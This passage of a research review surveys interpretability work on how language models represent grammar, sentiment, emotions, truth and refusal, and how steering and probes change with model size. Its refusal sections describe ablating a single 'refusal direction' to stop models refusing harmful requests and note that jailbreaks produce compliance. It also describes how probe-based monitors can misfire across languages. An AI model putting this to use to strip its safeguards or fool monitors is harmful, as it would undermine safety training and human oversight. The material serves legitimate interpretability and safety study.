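*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt a simple trend with model size in grammar. It studied how models choose verb forms in 29 languages, for example "speaks" after "he" and "speak" after "I" in English.

They ran a model on a prompt with one pronoun, replaced the output of a single attention head with its output for another pronoun, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb form. They repeated this for every head to map how much each one matters in that language. They then correlated the maps for different languages within each model. A correlation of 1 means the same heads matter in the same proportions.

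Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. The maps were much less similar when one language was Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, where the tested verbs keep the same form. English changes the verb only in the third person singular, and only there were its maps closer to those of languages like Spanish. So the sharing depends on whether two languages require the same operation. Gidi and colleagues cite work that finds sharing for meaning, facts and even refusals, but a model can't share a grammatical distinction between two languages if one of them lacks it.

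They also compared models of different sizes, including the five BLOOM models Zeng and colleagues used and three Qwen2 models with 0.5B to 7B parameters. Similarity rose with size in some families and flattened or changed little in others. Better accuracy in a language wasn't reliably associated with more similar maps either.

This doesn't directly contradict the BLOOM results of Zeng and colleagues, since two models could represent the meaning of sentences equally well and still use their attention heads differently to do so. Larger models also usually have more heads, which makes the correlations hard to compare across sizes. Gidi and colleagues tested each model only on verbs it conjugated correctly, which partly controls for knowledge, because a larger model can't score higher just by knowing more verb forms. If the size trend in other studies comes mainly from larger models having learned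 more languages well, we would expect a weaker trend here.

Similarity tended to rise as BLOOM 1.7B trained from 1,000 to 300,000 steps, so training can increase sharing across languages even when the number of heads stays fixed.

### English and Mandarin in three model families

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) measured how much English and Mandarin share concepts by grouping hidden states into clusters and treating each cluster as a concept. For every sentence, they calculated the fraction of its activity that belonged to each concept. To get the shared mass of two sentences, they took the smaller of the two fractions for each concept and added these up. If the fractions for three concepts are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in English and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in Mandarin, the shared mass is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7.

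They compared translations with randomly paired sentences. The excess is the difference between the two, averaged over layers.

| Model | Translations | Random pairs | Excess | Highest excess in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 0.101 |
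| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 0.082 |

Shared mass for translations is highest in the 32B model, but from Qwen3 4B to 32B it rises by only 0.041, compared with 0.051 for random pairs. The whole increase therefore comes from overlap unrelated to the meaning of a particular sentence, and the excess over random pairs falls slightly. The highest excess in any layer also falls, so averaging over more layers doesn't explain the decline.

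Differences between model families look more like effects of training data than of size. GPT-2 was trained almost entirely on English, so its lack of sharing with Mandarin is unsurprising at any size. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are about the same size, but the excess is nearly twice as large in Qwen3, whose training data covers 119 languages and dialects.

The decline within Qwen3 is small and doesn't show that larger models share less across languages. At a typical layer, more than half of the tokens belonged to no cluster. Specht and colleagues note that some of the excess may also come from punctuation and sentence structure. Still, the result doesn't support a rising trend, and it shows that leaving out a baseline could easily make one appear.

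### Changing the data without changing the size

Comparisons between released models can't cleanly separate the effects of size and data, because developers usually change both. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Four had the same 12-layer design and about 178 million parameters, but the share of English in their training data ranged from 20% to 90%. They trained another model without English.

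They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each dictionary feature's activity was spread over the languages. The score is 0 for a feature active in only one of the five languages, 0.43 for one split evenly between two, and 1 for one spread evenly over all five. In every mixture, scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6.

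A shared middle region can therefore form without a dominant language or billions of parameters. A feature for commas would also score highly for even spread, so a high score doesn't prove that a feature represents a concept. However, Harrasse and colleagues also traced circuits for prompts, including one about the four seasons, and again found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers.

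The researchers did not find the pattern in their 4-layer models, which had about 69 million parameters, and they suggest that a model must reach a minimum size to show it. The evidence for a minimum is weak because the smaller models also learned from different text, a set of simple children's stories. The smaller models' layers all had similar scores, so these models lacked distinct stages, but they may still have had shared features.

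Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, studied 26 training snapshots of a single model, EuroLLM 1.7B. In one example, they averaged the hidden states for "mill" from translation prompts in several languages, then inserted the average while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. If the model writes "moulin", French for "mill", the averaged states must have carried a concept that the model can express in a language they didn't come from.

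Inserting an averaged concept worked early in training and improved later, but how well it worked depended on each language's share of the data. Some improvements in the score also didn't show that the model translated any better. For example, when translating from French to English, the model often copied "coin", which means "corner" in French, and inserting the averaged concept could make it translate such a word instead. The model's size stayed the same throughout.

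### Models that know only one language

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared separate models, each trained on a single language. This ruled out the possibility that languages share concepts only because one model has to fit them all into the same parameters. They gave translated sentences to pairs of these models and measured similarity with CKA, the score that compares the dot products between inputs. They also shuffled the sentence pairs to guard against the inflation of CKA that Gröger and colleagues described.

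On one set of translations, CKA averaged 0.78 for matched sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones across 36 language pairs. Five models of about one billion parameters from different research groups averaged 0.71 and 0.18 on the same sentences. These results address some of Specht and colleagues' doubts about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. GPT-2 may share nothing with Mandarin because it was trained on so little of it, but a model trained only on Chinese develops a geometry similar to that of one trained only on English.

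Similarity also rose with every increase in training data, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes per language. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes had the same architecture, with 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes had 125 million, so two of the three increases in data involved no change in size. Zhou and colleagues say that similarity also strengthens with model size, but the larger models were trained on at least ten times as much data, so the effect of size can't be isolated.

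CKA ignores rotation, though. If true and false statements differed along (1,0) in English and along (0,1) in German, and everything else was rotated in the same way, CKA would still be 1, but a truth probe trained on English would give every German statement a score of zero.

Zhou and colleagues tried to undo the rotation by fitting one rotation for each pair of models on about 4,000 translated sentences and applying it to new sentences. The nearest hidden state in the other model then belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the fitted rotation.

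They also took the English model's hidden states for a country, rotated them, and inserted them into a model of another language while it was completing a sentence about a different country's capital. The inserted country's capital became more probable in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Random hidden states achieved about 50%, and unrotated ones did worse. Zhou and colleagues describe successful cases as flipping the prediction, but their measure counts any increase in probability, even if the model would still name the original capital.

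These experiments are strong evidence that learning about the same world in different languages produces similar concepts. They don't show that a multilingual model represents those concepts along the same directions across languages, because each pair of models needed a fitted rotation. The insertion experiment on EuroLLM comes closer to showing this because it used no rotation.

### When a few directions dominate

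Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found that the choice of measure can determine whether a model appears to share concepts across languages. They applied four measures to 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters.

In many of these models, two directions account for 98% of the variance between hidden states in some layers, even when the hidden states have thousands of dimensions. A measure called dominance keeps only the directions that account for most of the variance, then counts how often a token looks more typical of another language than of its own. This score was very high in several models, which would suggest that these models treat all languages alike.

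Linear probes revealed the mistake. A probe could identify the language no better than chance from the directions that the measure had kept, but with 96% to 99% accuracy from those it had discarded. The models had encoded the language in these discarded directions, along which their activations vary less.

A better measure was neighbour overlap, which is how often tokens from other languages appear among each token's five nearest neighbours, using every dimension. To check the measures, Holmström and colleagues trained each model on tasks in English and tested it in other languages. The table gives the average accuracy as the transfer score.

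| Model | Dominance | Neighbour overlap | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| OPT 6.7B (mostly English) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM 4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

XGLM, a multilingual model, and OPT have similar dominance scores but differ in neighbour overlap. Across the 21 models, neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, or 0.84 after controlling for parameter count. The correlation for CKA was only 0.14, so Zhou and colleagues' rotation and insertion experiments are more convincing than their CKA scores.

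Neighbour overlap is higher in BLOOM 7.1B than in BLOOM 560M, which agrees with the results of Zeng and colleagues. Across model families, however, size predicts overlap poorly. SmolLM3 has fewer than half the parameters of BLOOM 7.1B or OPT 6.7B but much higher overlap than either. Training BLOOM 560M to follow instructions raised its overlap from 0.25 to 0.37, almost the level of BLOOM 7.1B, which is 13 times its size.

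Even neighbour overlap doesn't measure whether the neighbours mean the same thing, because a French token counts as shared if its neighbours come from any other language. A more direct test would be to train a truth probe on English statements and test it on their translations at every model size.

Such a test could succeed even if a probe can still detect the language. If a hidden state is the sum of a language vector and a truth vector, an English truth probe can rank Spanish statements perfectly, though the language vector may shift all their scores up or down together. This shift would not change AUROC within Spanish, but a monitor with an alarm threshold set on English text could raise far too many alarms in Spanish, or almost none.

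## Whether sentiment, refusal and other concepts are single directions

A linear truth probe has one weight vector, so testing it on translations only shows whether one direction works in both languages. A model could share a concept across contexts along several directions, or along a curve. Models seem to use two directions to represent truth once statements contain "not". For sentiment, refusal and many other concepts, researchers have found useful single directions in models of various sizes, but few have checked whether larger models come closer to using just one direction for each concept.

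### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that separates positive from negative wording in GPT-2 small and in Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. In GPT-2 small, they used five methods to compute the direction from adjectives in template film reviews. The resulting directions were similar, with cosines from 0.73 to 0.99.

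To measure how much the model's behaviour depended on the sentiment direction, the researchers removed it from Pythia 2.8B's hidden states on real film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which suggests that the model stores a summary of each phrase's sentiment at the punctuation after it.

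When Tigges and colleagues swapped GPT-2 small's activity at the emotional words between positive and negative reviews, its prediction reversed in 97% of cases. Swapping only the part of that activity along the sentiment direction reversed it in 58%, so the direction didn't account for the whole effect. They suspected that it might be the largest common component of several more specific directions.

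They also point out that the number of directions depends partly on how one describes them. If x marks emotional words and y separates positive from negative ones, positive words lie along x + y and negative words along x − y. One could call this a single two-ended sentiment direction or two separate directions.

This early study can't show a trend with model size because each model did a different task. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma et al., 2025) later probed Llama models of several sizes and found that positive and negative sentiment was easiest to read in the middle layers.

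In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of sentiment a single direction fails to capture. They had GPT-4o write 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, such as a restaurant announcing a new reservation time clearly or confusingly. GPT-4o phrased each version in eight styles, such as formal, casual or for children. For each event and style, they subtracted the bad outcome's hidden state from the good outcome's.

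Averaged over new events, these differences pointed almost exactly along one shared direction, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But that direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of an individual difference. Both results can hold because averaging cancels whatever varies between events. If a fifth of each squared length lies along the shared direction, and the rest points in an unrelated direction for each of the 33 test events, averaging shrinks the squared length of the unrelated part to 0.8/33, or 0.024. The cosine is then √(0.2/0.224), or 0.94.

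Every difference-in-means direction involves the same kind of averaging, so a stable direction may not capture most of a concept. Some of what lies outside the direction must come from the details of each event. But Du and colleagues could also use this remainder to predict the tone and intended audience better than with shuffled labels, so part of it is systematic. They tested one model from each of three families, so their results don't show how model size affects this.

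### Emotions

If sentiment has several components, emotions are obvious candidates. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They computed each emotion's vector by taking the average hidden state over its stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varied most.

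The largest axis of variation among the emotion vectors accounts for 26% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, or how pleasant each emotion is. The second accounts for 15% and has a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, or intensity. So although the positive–negative direction is the largest, most of the variation between emotions lies outside it.

Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this layout surprising, since simpler word representations might have a similar one. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested that possibility on newly generated stories, using static word vectors, which are the same in every context. Averages of these vectors were enough to detect emotions, even on new topics and in stories that never named the emotion. A story about a desperate man contains many words that often appear near "desperate". The static vectors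 for the emotion words alone reproduced most of the result, and directions fitted on whole stories beat them by only 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC.

Other tests on Claude are harder to explain by vocabulary. In one message, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, made the hidden states in later layers point more towards "terrified".

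Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the emotion is irrelevant to the current words. A probe for 15 emotions was right 39% to 83% of the time across five kinds of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content. Again, high accuracy on held-out examples poorly predicted how a probe would behave on other text.

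The study covers only one model, but *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applies the same method to three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The table includes the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions effectively share the variance. The ratio is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components. It is 1 if one direction has all the variance and 5 if five share it equally.

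| Gemma 2 base model | Variance on the first direction | Participation ratio | Correlation with valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 31.6% | 6.9 | 0.711 |
| 9B | 29.8% | 7.3 | 0.715 |
| 27B | 26.7% | 8.4 | 0.720 |

The first direction's share fell with model size, including in the instruction-tuned versions, although Hollowell had predicted that it would rise. The larger models therefore use more directions to represent emotions, but the first direction tracked valence about equally well at every size. A simple classifier picked the right emotion for new stories about equally often at each size, so the extra directions didn't make the emotions easier to tell apart.

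This is the most direct evidence on whether a family of concepts collapses towards one direction as models grow, and it suggests the opposite. But it comes from only three model sizes, and differences in training could have caused the trend, because Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model and trained the 27B model from scratch.

The choice of layer can also create an apparent trend with model size. The correlation between the second direction and arousal rises from 0.50 in the 2B base model to 0.67 in the 27B, but measuring the 2B model one layer later gives 0.66, which removes nearly all of the rise. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* that in Google's Gemma 4 E4B, the correlation between the first direction and valence reached 0.79 at layer 13 for one set of stories, then dropped to nearly zero by layer 18.

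Other results on model size are mixed. Hollowell reports that Zhang and Zhong found emotions easier to separate in larger Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg extracted a direction for pain from each of 25 models. These directions separated painful sentences from similar painless ones about equally well in models from 2B to 72B parameters.

### A thousand concepts from stories

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extended the story method to 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety. Each concept is paired with an opposite. For example, reward hacking, which means exploiting how success is scored, is paired with genuine pursuit of a goal. For each pair, two language models wrote 2,000 stories in five languages and ten genres. Stories on the two sides of a pair share a setup, so they should differ mainly in the concept. The concept's vector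 is the difference-in-means direction.

When the researchers left out one language and tested the vectors on it, the median AUROC was at least 0.997. When they left out a genre instead, it was at least 0.999. They also searched chats and web pages for text whose hidden states pointed along each concept's vector, and found real examples of every concept. The vectors transfer impressively well, although the objection about vocabulary may apply here too, because stories about deception will contain words associated with deception in any genre.

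Scherbakov and colleagues also found that vectors for the same concept can classify well yet point in quite different directions. Vectors computed from eight stories per side separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two such vectors for the same concept, computed from different stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose above 0.9. Two different directions for one concept may therefore be noisy estimates of a single direction, and studies that count directions have to rule this out.

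All six models in the study have 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the evidence that single directions work for many concepts is limited to models of about that size. The stories are public, so researchers could run them on models of other sizes.

### Refusal

Refusal is the best-known example of a concept claimed to be a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that affected refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

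This is strong evidence that such a direction exists in models across a 40-fold range of sizes, but it doesn't show a trend with size or that the direction is unique. Arditi and colleagues chose the most effective direction for each model, so they would have ended up with one direction even if others worked equally well.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others and found what they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

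λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ

in which v₁ to vₖ are perpendicular directions and none of the λs is negative. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues required every direction in the cone to control refusal and checked this on 256 random samples from each cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

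If refusal depended on only one direction, moving a hidden state at right angles to it would not affect refusal. The cones suggest that later layers respond to several directions in the same way. Again, the result shows only that the cones exist. To establish a trend with model size, one would have to compare the largest cone found at each model size and account for wider hidden states giving the search more directions to try.

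Kazei found something similar in a different kind of refusal, where a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. Three methods gave directions for Qwen3 1.7B that were 50 to 81 degrees apart, and steering with any of them made most wrong answers begin like refusals. Only about a third of those answers became real refusals, and forcing the opening words had the same result. The directions seem to control how a reply starts more than whether the model declines to answer.

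*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were distinct, and the safety-related ones were closer to one another than to the rest. But steering with any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. A feature dictionary helped explain this by showing that the categories shared a core of refusal features, while each also had its own features that affected the style of the refusal.

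Models may also represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026) recounts work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Under some jailbreaks, the model complied even though its hidden states still represented the request as harmful. Probe results for harmfulness and refusal could therefore change differently with model size, so the trend for one can't be inferred from the other.

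### Refusal in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction computed in one language works in others. They applied a direction computed from English prompts to many other languages, then did the same with directions from three non-English languages. The directions transferred almost perfectly between languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

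The exception was Yoruba, where the model's safety training had worked poorly. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. Refusal directions transferred broadly if they came from languages where safety training had worked at least partly. Directions from languages where it had largely failed didn't reliably change refusals in any language, including others where it had largely failed.

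This may reflect how the directions are extracted rather than whether languages share one. If a model seldom refuses in a language, the difference between its hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts will reflect harm much more than refusal. The model could still have a shared refusal direction that prompts in that language don't activate. Ivanova found that the angle between two languages' directions only partly predicted whether one would work in the other, so researchers still need to test behaviour as well as measure cosines. She used one model, and it is still unknown whether transfer between languages improves with model size.

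### Days in a circle

Some concepts can't fit along one direction even in principle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used feature dictionaries to find circular arrangements of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If Monday is day 0, day k lies at about

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, adding three days is a rotation by about 154 degrees, and counting past Sunday needs no special rule. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions about which day or month comes a given time after another.

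With only the first coordinate, Tuesday (k = 1) and Sunday (k = 6) would be identical, so the concept needs both coordinates. A linear probe for any one day can still work perfectly, because each day's point on the circle lies further in its own direction than any other day's point. A linear probe that accurately detects Tuesday therefore doesn't show whether the day of the week has a single direction.

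It is less clear whether positions between two days have a meaning. Engels and colleagues think the circles represent time as continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers another explanation, that some hidden states seem to lie between two days because the preceding text shifts all seven days together. To distinguish the two explanations, it takes sentences from the web that end in a weekday, swaps in each of the seven days and subtracts the average of the seven resulting hidden states. The circles appear in both GPT-2 and models many times its size, but no one has shown that they become more or less regular as models grow.

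### Hierarchies

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, such as the chain from Tokyo to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia. For each step, they fitted a linear map from the hidden state of the lower item to that of the higher one, and used it to get a direction for each higher category. They tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting. For example, they fitted maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

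The maps worked on new branches, but each domain used its own small set of directions. Items within those sets were arranged similarly across domains. If "belongs to" is one concept, cities and athletes share a pattern for it but not a direction. This supports the view that directions depend on context, and also suggests a kind of generality that a probe moved from one domain to another wouldn't detect.

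Sakata and colleagues made a rare comparison of model sizes with knowledge held roughly fixed by using only examples that all four models answered correctly. Averaged over the five domains, accuracy fell from 85% for Llama 3.2 3B to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 82% for Qwen3 8B to 78% for Qwen3 14B. Steering with the directions also worked less often on the larger model in each pair.

Greater knowledge can't help the larger models here, and their advantage disappears, as we would expect if knowledge explained most of the usual gain from size. But two pairs are too few to establish a decline, and the Llama models come from different releases. The filter used multiple-choice questions, so it could also have passed some lucky guesses.

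### Concepts as clusters

Specht and colleagues, whose comparison of English and Mandarin found no increase in sharing from Qwen3 4B to 32B, don't assume that concepts are directions at all. They look for concept manifolds, regions of any shape in which hidden states lie close together. At each layer, the method has four steps:

1. Collect the hidden states of 100,000 tokens and scale each to the same length.
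2. Compress them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep each point near its original neighbours.
3. Find dense clusters of at least 50 points with an algorithm called HDBSCAN, and leave the remaining points unassigned.
4. Give each token a degree of membership in every cluster, between 0 and 1.

To compare two models, Specht and colleagues don't need to match their clusters. They take two tokens, i and j, and calculate how similar the tokens' memberships are within one model:

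similarity = 1 − ½ × (sum over clusters of |membership of i − membership of j|)

Suppose the two tokens have memberships of (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2) in the first model. The differences add up to 0.2, so the similarity is 0.9. If the similarity is 0.3 in the second model, the two similarities differ by 0.6. The alignment score is 1 minus the average absolute difference over all pairs.

Unassigned tokens raise this score because they have zero membership in every cluster, so any two of them count as identical. Two unrelated sets of clusters would have an expected score of about 0.63 if each left 55% of tokens unassigned, as happens in a typical layer, and assigned every other token fully to one of many clusters. Successive training stages of one 8B model scored above 0.8, which is well above that level but less impressive than it would be if unrelated clusters scored near zero.

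Qwen3 models of different sizes had similar clusters at similar relative depths, while the clusters in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were much less similar. Training therefore seems to affect the clusters more than size does. In Qwen3 8B, 53% of the labelled clusters represented grammar and 40% represented meaning. The method doesn't test whether a concept's representation is curved, because it would also find clusters that differ along an ordinary direction.

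### More abstract and less linear at once

A concept does not seem to need a single direction to be abstract. A model that arranges the days of the week in the same circle in diaries, timetables and Spanish text has a general representation of them, even though a single direction cannot capture the circle. Larger models could therefore form more general concepts while single-direction probes capture less of each one.

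Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, show that models can converge on a structure that no single direction captures. In 23 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, they measured how the hidden state for a word moves when the prompt asks about, say, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The hidden state moved differently for each word, and the main direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Yet the pattern of movements was similar across models. Models whose patterns were closer to that of Qwen2.5 32B tended to have higher MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.78), while the correlation with model size was only 0.31. Some of this may reflect shared training data, since several of the other models also belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

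Hollowell also estimated the local dimension of the Gemma 2 emotions, which is the number of independent ways to move from one emotion to its near neighbours. It was about 4.3 at every model size, while the participation ratio rose with size from 6.9 to 8.4. A circle has a local dimension of 1 but needs two directions, so the widening gap could mean that the emotions' arrangement becomes more curved in larger models. The estimate can't establish this because it uses only 171 points and has no margin of error.

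Wu and Wei found that a probe with a hidden layer did no better than a linear one on their safety concepts, which is evidence that those concepts are represented linearly. But a linear probe can also do well on yes/no labels when the underlying representation is curved. For example, when a model represents the days of the week as a circle, Saturday and Sunday are next to each other, so a straight line separates the weekend from the working week perfectly.

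A better test would use a concept with many values, such as emotion. At each model size, a researcher could fit three classifiers, one using the best single direction, one using the best five directions and one using a small nonlinear network, and test each on a context not used for fitting. The invented error rates below show two ways a larger model could improve.

| Error in a new context | Small model | Larger model, more linear | Larger model, less linear |
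|---|---|---|---|
| Best single direction | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Best five directions | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the concept has become more general, but a study that used only single directions would show no improvement. If the nonlinear network also did clearly better than any linear classifier, the concept would be curved as well as spread over several directions. Each model would need the same number of labels, and its hidden states would have to be compressed to the same number of dimensions, because otherwise extra width could produce the same pattern. The stories released by Scherbakov and colleagues cover five languages and ten genres that could be held out for this test.

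## Whether steering works better in larger models

A probe can read a concept from a direction that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose two entries of a hidden state are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers use only the second. A probe on the first entry would classify every statement correctly, yet changing that entry would have no effect on the output. Steering can therefore test whether a model uses a direction. If larger models rely on more general concepts, steering should work at least as well in them, including on text unlike the data used to find the direction.

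### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark ran this test on LLaMA-2 13B and 70B. They gave each model two Spanish translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third to label. While the model read the third statement, they shifted its hidden states at the last word and the punctuation after it. None of the directions came from translation statements, so the experiment also tests whether the directions transfer to them.

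Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. The normalised indirect effect of making false statements look true is

effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises D for false statements to 0.1, the effect is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The same formula applies to making true statements look false, and the effect can exceed 1 if the shift overshoots.

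| Direction fitted on | Method | False to true, 13B | 70B | True to false, 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
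| | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Both number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

With logistic regression, the steering effect is larger in the 70B model in all ten cases. With difference-in-means, it is smaller in seven of the ten, and the three increases all come from number comparisons. For the directions fitted on cities, the false-to-true effect rises from 0.13 to 0.55 with logistic regression but falls from 0.77 to 0.58 with difference-in-means. Someone who tried only logistic regression would conclude that truth becomes much easier to steer as models get larger.

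### Why the method matters

The two methods differ in what they guarantee. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average hidden states of true and false statements, and v = μ₊ − μ₋. Adding v to the average false statement gives exactly the average true one. Whatever weights u later layers use to read the hidden state,

u·(μ₋ + v) = u·μ₊

Logistic regression gives a vector, w, that differs from v because it tilts away from features that interfere with truth. Marks and Tegmark scaled w so that adding it to the average false statement would give that statement the same probe score as the average true one. This works for the model only if later layers also use the probe's weights. If they use v, the shift covers only cos²φ of the distance between the two averages, where φ is the angle between w and v, so at 45 degrees it covers half.

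For the city directions in the 13B model, logistic regression has about a sixth of the effect of the difference in means, which would correspond to a tilt of about 66 degrees in the probe's weights. In the 70B model the two effects are nearly equal. The gain with logistic regression may therefore mean only that the probe's weights tilt less in the larger model. Extra width could reduce the tilt by reducing interference, with no change in the concept. This account doesn't explain why logistic regression slightly beats the difference in means at making true statements look false in the 70B model.

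The rows for both number comparisons give better evidence that abstraction grows with model size. The difference-in-means probe fitted on these comparisons labels more than 95% of the translations correctly in both models, but the false-to-true effect of its direction rises from 0.26 in the smaller model to 0.66 in the larger one. The larger model seems to make more use of a direction that covers both numbers and translations.

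The small effect in the 13B model may instead be due to the length of the steering vector. In that model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along opposite directions, so pooling them cancels most of the difference and leaves a short vector. A short shift has a small effect even if it points the right way. Trying the same direction at several strengths would show whether length explains the result.

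A large effect also doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. A direction computed from the difference between probable and improbable text, without truth labels, has a false-to-true effect of about 0.7 in both models. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true translations are also probable. Negated translations, where true statements are usually improbable, would have been a harder test.

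The 70B figures could be too low because part of the shift was applied at the closing punctuation, where that model doesn't summarise translations.

### Steering several sizes of one family

Most other comparisons use contrastive activation addition, a form of difference-in-means steering that Nina Rimsky and colleagues developed on Llama 2. Its examples are questions with two lettered answers, one of which shows the target behaviour.

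Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied this to refusal in the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models. They steered one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose the refusing answer. The peak effect fell with size, and they fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

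where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models. A curve with three constants can fit almost any three points that fall and then level off, so "scaling law" is a generous name for it.

Refusal is also an awkward behaviour to test steering on. Steering away from it worked better than steering towards it at every model size, and Ali and colleagues suspect this is because safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. A model that already refuses nearly as much as it can will seem hard to steer towards refusal, however it represents refusal internally.

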